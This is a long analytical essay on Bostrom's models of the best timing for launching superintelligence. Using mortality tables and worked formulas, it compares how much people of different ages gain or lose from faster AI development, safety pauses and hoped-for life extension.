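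This supports Adler's more basic objection. His approach judges policies by people's well-being over their whole lives, so we need only compare the lives people would have under each policy, and the badness of death is "ethically inert". He therefore sets aside the dispute between McMahan and Bradley, and he leaves open how much the earliest years should count. For adults, his approach preserves the difference in years. A 20-year-old who would otherwise live to about 80 loses about 60 years by dying now, while an 80-year-old who would otherwise live to about 89 loses about nine. If every year adds the same well-being, the 20-year-old still has over six times as much to lose.

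### Does value grow in proportion to years?

Chappell thinks we should usually try to give people as many years as possible, but accepts that some years matter more to a person's well-being than others, even if their health is the same. If extra years gradually become less valuable, the effect on the gap between what the young and the old lose depends on when we start counting.

Suppose value grows with the square root of years, so that four times as many years are worth only twice as much. If we count from today, the 20-year-old's future is worth 7.7 units and the 80-year-old's is worth 3.1, a ratio of 2.5 instead of the 6.4 we get when every year counts equally. If we count from birth, each person's loss is the square root of their whole lifespan minus the square root of the years they have already lived. The 20-year-old then stands to lose 4.5 units and the 80-year-old only 0.5, a ratio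 of almost nine. The same assumption about diminishing value can narrow the gap or widen it, depending on where we start counting. Counting from birth will appeal to people who think the old have already had most of what life offers.

Very short futures may also be worth less than their length suggests. Harris imagines a prisoner who is due to die at dawn and learns that the execution has been postponed by a month. The prisoner would probably not be overjoyed, because the approaching death would spoil the month. Harris thinks we can value life fully only if it has no fixed end, so that we can make plans. An ordinary 80-year-old, though, has no fixed date of death and can plan for next year.

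MacLean goes further, arguing that once people have lived a full life, living longer usually adds nothing to the value of that life, even if they stay healthy and have good reason to want more time. His argument relies on a difference between satisfying a person's interests and making their life as a whole better. A weekend at the beach is worth wanting, but one more or one fewer doesn't change how good a life was, and neither does a bad toothache twenty years ago. If Uncle Joe and Aunt Tillie both had full and happy lives, the six extra years Tillie lived make no difference to the value of their lives.

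MacLean allows for exceptions such as Édouard Manet, who painted some of his finest still lifes in his last weeks and so added to his achievement as an artist. But most people don't achieve anything so important in their last decade. MacLean also thinks a young person's death can be a tragedy because it prevents them from realising their potential. On this view, the 20-year-old could lose almost everything that would have made their life valuable, while the 80-year-old might lose nothing of that kind. The gap between their losses would be far wider than six to one. By the same reasoning, another twenty healthy years would add little value to the 80-year-old's life, which weakens the case for rushing to provide them.

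MacLean's argument is more convincing about how we judge a finished life than about what someone loses by dying. He accepts that more years may increase a person's total well-being, and a person can lose that well-being by dying. His examples also tend to remove one small pleasure at a time. Losing a single weekend may make no difference, but nine years contain more than 400 weekends, and losing all of them is not trivial. Campbell finds it very hard to deny that, within a normal lifespan, living longer in full health means living better.

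MacLean was writing in 2005 about perhaps twenty extra years, or fifty at most. His own holiday example suggests that a much longer life might be different. After two full and enjoyable weeks in Spain, a third week doesn't make the holiday a better one of its kind, but staying for three months or a year would be a different kind of trip, with different goals. Living for a thousand years might similarly allow kinds of achievement that are impossible in any present life. MacLean also accepts that our idea of a full life would change if people lived longer, though he doesn't think this gives us a reason to spend public money on extending lives.

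### Illness and old age

Some people may think an old person's years are worth less because they imagine pain and frailty. But illness can make a year worth less at any age, and a 25-year-old in constant pain might get less from each year than a healthy 85-year-old. On average, old people spend a larger share of their remaining years in poor health than young people do, so illness is a reason to value an average old person's future less. It is not a reason to value the years that life extension might add less, if the treatment works by keeping people healthy. MacLean's argument is unusual because he assumes good health from the start.

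Even people who are both old and ill may value their time highly. In 1998, Tsevat and colleagues found that hospitalised patients over 80 would give up little time in exchange for better health. Researchers can measure such preferences by asking how much of a year someone would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. For a person who would give up six months, a year in their present health is worth half a healthy year. If the 80-year-old in our example would give up only a tenth of their time, their 9.4 years would be worth about 8.5 healthy years to them.

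For judging how much illness reduces what old people have to lose, their own willingness to give up time for health is better evidence than a younger person's guess about how bad old age must be. But these choices don't show whether a year at 85 is worth as much as a year at 25, because the patients were comparing length of life with health. MacLean could also reply that people can strongly want more life without its adding to the value of their lives.

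## Why might faster AI be in the interest of people alive today?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because without new medicine everyone now alive will die anyway. He prefers this to the comparison critics often make with Russian roulette, since a person can avoid the danger of Russian roulette by declining to play.

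### From a side remark to a model

Bostrom noticed this argument long before 2026 but treated it as secondary. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) mainly concerned the vast number of people who could live if humanity spread through space. On that view, delay seemed bad, but extinction seemed far worse. If humanity could last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of delay. Bostrom also noted that speed matters more if we count only people who already exist, since they could die before the benefits arrive.

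Bostrom made the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014). On a person-affecting view, we have more reason to rush ahead with dangerous technologies, because almost everyone alive today will otherwise be dead within a century. But the book ends by treating the reduction of existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanently ruining humanity's future) as the main moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view.

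The economist Charles Jones (2024) modelled a society deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction in any given year. According to Bostrom's summary, the society could tolerate much more total risk if the AI also reduced deaths from ordinary causes. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* centres its analysis on this benefit to people alive today.

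### Launching now or never

His first model has only two options, which are to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. It has three inputs:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. Bostrom gets this by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding.
2. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying stays at about 0.07%, which gives the 1,400 years mentioned earlier (1 ÷ 0.0007).
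3. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

The first figure is a little low, since GeoRank's world average at age 30 is about 48 years, but the difference hardly matters next to 1,400 years. The 1,400 years is also an average. At a constant death rate, about 7% of people would die within the first century and half within about 970 years.

If *x* is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when:

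(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This limit is the break-even risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which launching still raises a person's expected remaining years. Bostrom also gives a general version that allows for life becoming better as well as longer:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If quality of life stays the same, the two *q*s cancel out and only the death rates matter.

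| Quality of life after success | Break-even risk if people then live 1,400 years | Break-even risk if they live 60 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

If success lets people live 1,400 years, improving their quality of life barely changes the break-even risk, which is already close to 100%. But if success adds only 20 years, doubling the quality of life also doubles the break-even risk. Someone who doubts that AI will cure ageing could therefore still accept a high risk if they expected AI to make life much better.

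A risk below the break-even point is not necessarily worth taking. Bostrom says in a footnote that *x* could more generally stand for the expected share of people the launch kills. One reader of the forum version used this to test the model with a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but nearly everyone would find the plan monstrous.

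Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that calling a 97% risk acceptable would be misleading. The model does not account for how the extra years are spread among people, or for the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. He added that killing people by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same.

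The model also leaves out all outcomes between a cure for ageing and universal death. Another reader argued that AI could leave many people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than dying. Including this possibility would lower the break-even risk. Bostrom mentions that AI might instead escape human control without killing everyone, a possibility that would make a launch more attractive.

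### The break-even risk at different ages

Replacing the average of 40 years with the American figures for each age gives a separate break-even risk for each group.

| Age | Average further years | Break-even risk if success brings 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.0 | 94% | 20% |
| 20 | 59.7 | 96% | 25% |
| 40 | 41.0 | 97% | 33% |
| 60 | 23.6 | 98% | 46% |
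| 80 | 9.4 | 99% | 68% |
| 90 | 4.6 | 99.7% | 81% |

The break-even risk depends on how the years a person could gain compare with the years they already have left. The 20-year-old has 59.7 years left and the 80-year-old has 9.4. Both figures are tiny next to 1,400 years, so both people would gain from a launch at almost any risk. A gain of only 20 years would roughly triple the 80-year-old's remaining life but add only about a third to the 20-year-old's.

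Suppose the extinction risk is 40% and success adds 20 years of life. Launching now would raise the 80-year-old's expected remaining years from 9.4 to 17.6, but lower the 20-year-old's from 59.7 to 47.8. If success instead left each of them with 1,400 years to live, the same launch would give both 840 expected years. The choice between launching now and never launching therefore divides old and young much more if AI brings modest medical progress than if it cures ageing.

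These figures assume that success would help the old as much as the young. If a treatment slowed ageing but couldn't repair damage already done, it might add 20 years to a 20-year-old's life and only three to an 80-year-old's. The 80-year-old's break-even risk would then be 24%, slightly below the 20-year-old's 25%. Old people have more reason than young people to accept a high risk only if the treatment works on people who are already old.

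### Impatience, better lives and diminishing value

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as this year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years, which economists call pure time preference. At his middle rate of 3% a year, a year 23 years from now counts half as much as a year now, and one a century away counts about 5% as much. His 1,400 years are then worth about 33 present years, and the average person's 40 are worth about 18. The break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%.

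He then supposes that life after success is twice as good, which makes the gamble more attractive again. Finally, he assumes that each additional year adds less value than the one before, so he raises the total number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. With this exponent, a person would risk death on a coin toss only if winning multiplied the total by at least 2.55.

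The table applies these changes cumulatively to the choice between now and never. The first column of percentages uses Bostrom's constant death rates. For the two ages, treating the remaining 59.7 and 9.4 years as fixed spans is simpler and more realistic.

| Break-even risk if success brings 1,400 years | Average person | Age 20 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 96% | 99% |
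| Later years count less, at 3% a year | 44% | 15% | 75% |
| Life after success is also twice as good | 72% | 57% | 87% |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | 61% | 47% | 78% |

Even if AI would cure ageing, the interests of young and old conflict again when people are impatient, meaning that they care mostly about the next few decades. A 20-year-old will probably live through those decades anyway, and so has little reason to risk losing them to get AI sooner, while an 80-year-old will miss most of them without a cure.

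It is doubtful that anyone should be this impatient about their own life. The 20-year-old would have to care only half as much about being alive at 43 as about being alive now. The estimate of diminishing value is uncertain for a different reason, which is that it comes from studies of ordinary lifespans, and nobody has had to choose between 40 years and 1,400.

In Bostrom's main models, developers can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. The best delay depends on the initial risk and how fast it falls. The table below gives his results for the average person if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

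| Best delay before launch | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count less, at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is also twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Even the best launch date can leave a very high risk. In the last row, the chance that the launch kills everyone is still 17.9% in the first case and 20.6% in the second. By then, the average person would lose more from another year of ordinary deaths and postponed benefits than they would gain in safety.

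Making life after success even better has a limited effect on the best delay. If life were ten times as good as it is now, and extra years didn't have diminishing value, the best delay at a 50% starting risk would fall from 6.7 years to 4.1. Once the benefit is large enough, the best delay depends mostly on people's chance of living to receive it, and a delay that makes AI much safer raises that chance. Impatient people have reason to launch later when AI only lengthens life, but they may have reason to launch sooner when it also makes life much better, because they dislike waiting for the better years.

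### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly until they can build AGI and then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that safety researchers may learn much more once they can study the actual system, because they could test how it fails, change it directly and use its own abilities to help with their work. Safety progress would slow down again after they solved the easiest problems.

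In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once AGI is possible, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk is 20% today, the best pause once AGI is possible is about nine months. If it is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years.

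In the same scenario, Bostrom also works out what would be best if developers could reach AGI sooner. For both starting risks, he finds that they should skip the entire five-year wait, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have been possible. In this scenario, the early years of waiting reduce risk too slowly to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

These rates of safety progress are assumed rather than measured. If researchers could learn nearly as much from earlier, weaker systems, there would be less reason to hurry towards AGI. The plan also fails if developers rush to AGI and then don't pause, perhaps because a competitor is only months behind. Bostrom recognises that competition could leave little room for a pause.

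Safety tests could make a pause more useful. In another version of the scenario, developers don't know the risk when AGI becomes possible, and consider seven values from 1% to 99% equally likely. Without tests, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years and launch with an average risk of 20.2%. With tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, the average pause rises to 3.2 years and the risk falls to 17.3%. The tests help only if developers are willing to act on bad results. In this scenario, they launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, so Bostrom thinks developers should plan how to respond to evidence instead of fixing a date.

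Bostrom also lists ways an attempt to pause could go wrong. Some countries might cheat, or the work might move to less careful developers. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance more suddenly afterwards. A temporary ban could become permanent. For reasons like these, he says his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

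### The dispute over people not yet born

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this disclaimer lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for a reckless argument. Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the long-term future, so Häggström was shocked to see him leave future people out. He calls Bostrom's promise to consider them in later work a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can tell critics of the conclusion that it merely follows from one point of view. Häggström fears that politicians or AI executives will use the paper to justify racing ahead, and complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

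Häggström also argues that a calculation about existing people should include what those people care about, and he cares about future generations. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess about public opinion, but the model does leave out any wish people have for humanity to outlive them.

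Several readers raised similar objections on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper. He replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or adopt it as his whole position. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex morality, and that philosophers can learn something by working out what each part implies. He had done the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on preventing climate change than on benefits for people today, and they leave debts to later generations.

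One critic replied that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to extinction. Suppose everyone became infertile but lived out happy lives. Most politicians would call that a catastrophe, even though nobody alive would die any sooner. This is a good reply to Bostrom's point about governments, because a model that counts only the remaining years of people alive today gives extinction no weight beyond the deaths it causes.

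The same critic imagined earlier generations using Bostrom's reasoning to gamble humanity's survival on remote chances of immortality. Under the go/no-go model, a remote chance wouldn't justify the gamble, since the average person needs about a 3% chance of success to break even. But a 10% chance of 1,400-year lives would have justified a 90% chance of extinction. If people in 1800 had taken that gamble, we would probably never have been born, and the model would not have included that as a loss.

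The AI researcher Matthew Barnett defended Bostrom's approach in the same discussion. He thinks we should usually do what benefits the billions of people who are alive now or soon will be. If every possible future person counts equally, their number is so large that the interests of everyone alive become almost irrelevant, which Barnett finds unacceptable. He argues that a pause would gravely harm living people by delaying medical progress. However, he says his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low, so he is not defending a launch at a risk near 97%.

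Philosophers disagree about person-affecting views in general, too. On these views, we may create people who would have good lives, but we have no duty to do so. In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024), Elliott Thornley argues that every version leads to implausible conclusions. The non-identity problem concerns choices that affect who is born. AI's launch date, for example, could change when people have children, and therefore which children they have. If a careless choice led to a worse world in 2080, many people living then could not say it had made them worse off, since they would not otherwise have existed. Yet their hardships still seem to be a reason to choose differently.

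We can give future people some weight without letting them outweigh everyone alive. Another reader recalculated Bostrom's delays for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for the living alone is eight months, which leaves the average person about 1,120 expected years of life. Those willing to give up the 10% could wait eleven years and still expect about 1,008. By Bostrom's formula, the longer delay would reduce the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

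Even this modest concern for future people changes the timing a lot, but the 10% is only an average. More than half of today's 80-year-olds would die during the eleven years and lose their chance of a longer life, while nearly all of today's 20-year-olds would live to see a much safer launch.

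## How long would it pay a person of each age to wait?

Bostrom says that old and sick people have reason to want an earlier launch than young and healthy people do, but he calculates the best delay only for an average person. Putting real death rates into his model gives a best delay for each age, ranging from none to more than twenty years.

### Bostrom's formula

The basic timing model in Bostrom's paper assumes that developers could launch superintelligence today, so any delay starts from the day a launch becomes possible. The model uses these quantities:

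- *t* is the number of years that developers wait.
- *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
- *m*₀ is the mortality hazard before the launch. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which gives people 40 more years on average.
- *m*₁ is the hazard after a successful launch. He sets it at 1/1400, or about 0.07% a year.

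After a wait of *t* years, the risk of catastrophe at launch is:

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*)

A person's expected remaining years are then:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) / *m*₁

The first part is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second part is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The optimal delay is the value of *t* that makes the total as large as possible:

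*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best delay is zero. For a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the expression in square brackets is about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or eight months.

The delay is so short because even the first year of waiting loses almost as many lives as it saves. During that year, the risk falls from 20% to 18%, which raises the chance of a successful launch by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so about 2% of people die because of the wait. Each later year removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so the benefit of waiting shrinks while people keep dying at the same rate.

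The formula also gives the risk at which people should stop waiting, which is (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). In this example it is 18.6%, whatever the starting risk. If the risk started at 50%, the best delay would be 9.4 years, and it would take 8.7 of those years to bring the risk down to 20%. Slower safety progress raises this threshold, because each year of waiting reduces the risk by less. A reader of the forum version of Bostrom's paper pointed out that if the risk fell by only 5% a year from 50%, under the model people should launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone.

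The same reader recalculated Bostrom's table of optimal delays and found one wrong entry, which doesn't affect the model. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a delay of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4 years. The 14.3 figure is correct for a starting risk of 80%.

### A hazard that rises with age

The constant hazard in Bostrom's model is a more serious problem. Americans with about 40 years left are around 41 years old, and their chance of dying within a year is about 0.2%. Bostrom's average person has the same life expectancy but a 2.5% chance of dying within a year, about the same as a 74-year-old American. The model therefore overstates how likely someone with 40 years left is to die during a short delay.

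A 2.5% yearly chance of dying doesn't match the death rate for the whole world either. About 62 million of roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. At 2.5%, there would be about 200 million deaths a year.

To correct this, we can replace *m*₀ with *m*(*a* + *t*), the hazard that a person now aged *a* will face after *t* years. This extension is this reference's own calculation, not Bostrom's. If *S*(*a*, *t*) is the person's chance of living another *t* years, their expected remaining years are:

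*E*(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *S*(*a*, *s*) d*s* + *S*(*a*, *t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) × 1400

As *t* increases, *S* falls at the rate *m*(*a* + *t*) × *S*, and *p* falls at the rate *r* × *p*. The rate of change of *E* is therefore:

d*E*/d*t* = *S*(*a*, *t*) × [1 − 1400 × *m*(*a* + *t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) + 1400 × *r* × *p*(*t*)]

Setting this to zero and dividing by 1,400 gives the condition for the best launch date:

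*m*(*a* + *t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) = *r* × *p*(*t*) + 1/1400

The left side is the loss from waiting a little longer, which is the chance of dying in that time and missing a launch that would have succeeded. The right side is the gain, which is mostly the reduction in catastrophe risk. The small extra term, 1/1400, is the value of the ordinary life the person lives in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the right side is larger. Adults' death rates rise with age while the remaining catastrophe risk falls, so once waiting stops being worthwhile, it doesn't become worthwhile again.

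The next table applies this condition to a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year. The hazards come from the American life table of Arias and colleagues. For people over 55, values between five-year ages are estimates. The last column gives a person's chance of both living until the launch and surviving it.

| Age today | Best delay | Risk at launch | Chance of reaching a successful launch |
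|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23 years | 1.7% | 95% |
| 40 | 15 years | 4.2% | 91% |
| 50 | 10 years | 6.9% | 88% |
| 60 | 6 years | 11% | 84% |
| 70 | 2 years | 16% | 81% |
| 80 | None | 20% | 80% |

An immediate launch would give everyone an 80% chance. Waiting until the date that is best for them would raise the 20-year-old's chance by 15 percentage points and the 70-year-old's by less than one.

The 20-year-old loses little if a cure for ageing arrives when they are 43. Their annual chance of dying is already about 0.07%, the same as Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so a cure would do almost nothing to lower it this year. They would benefit decades later, when they would otherwise be old.

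The 80-year-old, by contrast, would not benefit from waiting. The first year of waiting would reduce catastrophe risk by two percentage points, but the 80-year-old has a 4.6% chance of dying in that year. At this starting risk, waiting benefits only people whose annual risk of death is below about 2.7%. According to Social Security Administration figures, American men pass that level at about 73 and women at about 77.

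Illness can have the same effect as age. The 40-year-old in the earlier example, whose disease leaves five years to live on average, has about a 20% chance of dying each year. That person should want an immediate launch even if the starting risk were 50%.

### Faster and slower safety work

Nobody knows how quickly safety work would reduce the risk, so this table varies that rate and keeps the starting risk at 20%.

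| | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's average person | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| Age 20 | 25 years | 23 years | 9 years |
| Age 40 | 8 years | 15 years | 6 years |
| Age 60 | None | 6 years | 4 years |
| Age 80 | None | None | 1.5 years |

When the risk falls quickly, the best waiting times for different ages are closer together. If the risk halves every year, even the 80-year-old gains from waiting a year and a half, and the 20-year-old has little reason to wait more than nine years because almost no risk is left by then.

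If progress is only 1% a year, launching immediately is best in Bostrom's model, since waiting reduces the risk so little. But a 20-year-old would do better to wait 25 years, even though the risk would then be almost 16%, because they would lose very little by waiting.

A higher starting risk lengthens everyone's best delay. If the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, the best delay would be 29 years for a 20-year-old, 19 for a 40-year-old, 11 for a 60-year-old and three for an 80-year-old. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow. For people under 50, that conclusion depends on assuming they have an old person's risk of dying. He advises readers of the forum version not to fixate on his exact numbers, which are mainly illustrative.

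A steady fall of 10% a year for more than two decades may also be unrealistic. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, safety work goes fastest just after AGI becomes possible. If the risk is 20% at the start of the pause, the best pause in that scenario would be about four months for someone aged 80, 1.3 years at 60, six years at 40 and 19 years at 20. People of all these ages would gain from a short pause and would disagree only about its length.

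### One launch date for everyone

Whatever launch date developers or governments choose applies to everyone. The next table shows expected remaining years, to the nearest ten, for four possible dates. The figures again use a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year.

| Age today | Launch now | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,120 | 1,230 | 1,300 | 1,350 |
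| 40 | 1,120 | 1,220 | 1,280 | 1,270 |
| 60 | 1,120 | 1,180 | 1,160 | 930 |
| 80 | 1,120 | 920 | 580 | 60 |

The old have far more to lose than the young from a launch at the wrong time for their age. An immediate launch would give the 20-year-old about a sixth fewer expected years than a 20-year delay would. A 20-year delay would give the 80-year-old about 95% fewer expected years than an immediate launch would. All these figures depend on a successful launch giving 1,400 years to people of every age, including those who are already frail.

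The 20-year-old and the 60-year-old would both do better with a ten-year delay than with an immediate launch, while the 80-year-old would do worse. The conflict over a delay of that length is mainly between people over about 63 and everyone else.

Most people are younger than that, so adding up everyone's expected years favors a substantial delay. If the people now alive kept dying at 0.76% a year, a delay of about eleven years would give them the most years in total. Their death rate will rise as they age, which lowers the best delay to an estimated ten years or so, roughly fifteen times the eight months that Bostrom's constant hazard gives. In this total, modest gains for many people outweigh the 80-year-old's loss of nearly half their expected years, and whether that is fair is a separate question.

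### The cost of waiting 60 to 90 days

The delays people actually propose are usually much shorter. In November 2026, Dario Amodei suggested that a developer that has built a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. If such a wait postponed the launch of superintelligence by the same number of days, each person's loss would be their chance of dying in that time.

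| Age | Chance of dying in 60 days | Chance of dying in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 80 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Even the longer wait carries only about a 1-in-5,700 chance of death for the 20-year-old, compared with about 1 in 90 for the 80-year-old. By the Social Security Administration's death rates, an 80-year-old man has about a 1.4% chance of dying within 90 days, and a woman of the same age about 1.0%. Worldwide, 10 to 15 million people would die during a wait of this length.

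Whether the 80-year-old gains from waiting depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. At a catastrophe risk of 20%, a 90-day wait would lower the 80-year-old's chance of reaching a successful launch by about 0.9 percentage points through ordinary death. If safety work reduced the risk by 10% a year, the wait would remove only about 0.5 points of catastrophe risk, so the 80-year-old would lose slightly. At 70% a year, the fast rate in Bostrom's scenario, it would remove about five points, and the 80-year-old would gain substantially. The break-even rate is about 17% a year. The 20-year-old would gain at both the 10% and 70% rates.

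Amodei's wait would apply before each much stronger model, so several waits could add up. Four would take between eight months and a year, during which the 80-year-old would have a 3% to 5% chance of dying and the 20-year-old less than 0.1%. The waits might not delay new medicines by that much, though, because developers could use a model for medical research while waiting to use it to build its successor. That would reduce the harm to old people while preserving the time for safety work.

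### Would each generation ask for more time?

Another reader of the forum version of Bostrom's paper suspected that under a model that counts only the living, the time to launch might never come. Suppose the living have 40 years left on average and the best wait under the model is three years. A year later, some people have died and others have been born, but the average is still 40 years. The reader argued that the best wait would then still be three years, and that this would repeat forever.

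This regress doesn't happen in Bostrom's basic model, because the risk falls while people wait. If the risk starts at 25.6% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in the model is three years. A year later the risk is 23.0%, and the best delay is two years. It is always best to launch when the risk reaches 18.6%, whoever is alive by then. The regress would arise only if safety work stalled or people kept discovering that the risk was higher than they had thought.

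The objection is stronger once hazards depend on age. A 20-year-old who wants a launch in 23 years will still want the same launch date at 30, if safety work goes as expected. But when they are 43, there will be new 20-year-olds who also have time to wait. With the risk at 1.7%, this second group would do best to wait another 11 years. The 20-year-olds after them would prefer about seven years more. Each extra delay is shorter than the last because there is less risk left to remove, but together the three groups would have postponed the launch by about 41 years.

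Bostrom warns in a footnote that decision-makers could put off a launch indefinitely. If the people who control the launch are always neither very old nor very sick, they may have good reason to wait for decades, and by then a new group may be in charge with its own reasons for delay. He compares this with a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps balking at the cold water. The swimmer delays because they care far more about the next minute than about later ones, but a series of decision-makers could keep delaying even if each of them were perfectly consistent.

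The delay would be much shorter if the decision reflected the interests of everyone alive at the time. Births would keep the average death rate down, but some people would always be old. If about 0.76% of the living continued to die each year, launching after about eleven years, when the risk had fallen to about 6%, would best serve their combined interests. That is only a little later than the best date for the people alive today.

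Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, since any of them could decide to launch. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. But the first postponement matters far more to the 80-year-old than the later ones do. Fewer than 4% of today's 80-year-olds would live even 20 years, so hardly any would still be alive when the second group of 20-year-olds asked for more time.

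## How likely is the life extension that the argument depends on?

Bostrom's timing models give everyone who survives a successful launch about 1,400 more years on average, starting on launch day. For an 80-year-old, that prospect is nearly the whole case for speed. It depends on five steps:

1. Someone builds superintelligence.
2. The superintelligence finds treatments that stop or reverse ageing.
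3. The treatments pass tests of safety and effectiveness.
4. Ordinary old people can get them.
5. They work on bodies that ageing has already damaged.

The first step doesn't affect whether a launch is worth the risk, because if nobody can build the AI, there is neither a danger nor a cure. The chances of the other four steps multiply. If each had a 60% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, an old person who survived the launch would have only a 13% chance of getting a treatment that worked.

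Bostrom calls his figure conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides, but it is conservative only if all the steps succeed. When readers of the forum version questioned the figure, he replied that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily to show that life expectancy could rise even at high levels of AI risk.

### The wait between launch and treatment

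Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then take time to reach people around the world. But in his main models, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence is launched. A superintelligence might find a drug in days, but people would still have to make it, test it and distribute it. Testing for effects that appear after ten years would take ten years, unless the AI could predict very accurately how the drug affects the body.

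Testing is slow even for a drug found with AI. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of its drug rentosertib, which treats lung scarring rather than ageing. Phase 3 is usually the last stage of testing before approval, which the lead investigator expects to take three to four years if things go well. Between 15% and 20% of today's 80-year-olds will die in that time.

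A treatment that stopped ageing might take less time to prove effective. Suppose 1,000 people aged 80 receive a treatment and another 1,000 don't. About 46 of the untreated group would die within a year. If the treatment gave people a 20-year-old's death rate, about one of the treated group would die, and the benefit would be obvious. If it cut death rates by only a tenth, about 41 would die, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

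A one-year trial would miss harms that take longer to appear, such as slow-growing cancers. An 80-year-old might reasonably accept that uncertainty, while a 20-year-old could wait for better evidence. The gap could therefore be shorter for old people if doctors and regulators let them take the treatment first.

If the gap were ten years, only about 23% of today's 85-year-olds would live to receive the treatment, even if the launch happened today. The rest would bear the risk of the launch and gain no life extension from it. The next table shows the chance that launching one year sooner would save a person from dying just before the treatment arrived, assuming that the launch succeeds and the treatment works.

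| Age today | Treatment at launch | Treatment 10 years later | Treatment 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3% |
| 70 | 2% | 3.5% | 5% |
| 80 | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| 85 | 8% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 90 | 14% | 3% | Under 1% |

With no gap between launch and treatment, the oldest people gain most from an earlier launch. With a ten-year gap, people aged about 80 gain most, and with a twenty-year gap, people aged about 70 do. A long gap therefore gives very old people less reason to want speed but gives 60-year-olds more, because they will be at greater risk of dying when the treatment is close.

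A gap also shortens the best delay for people who can expect to live through it. With a ten-year gap, a person's best delay is roughly the same as for someone ten years older in the model without a gap. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the 60-year-old's best delay drops from six years to about two.

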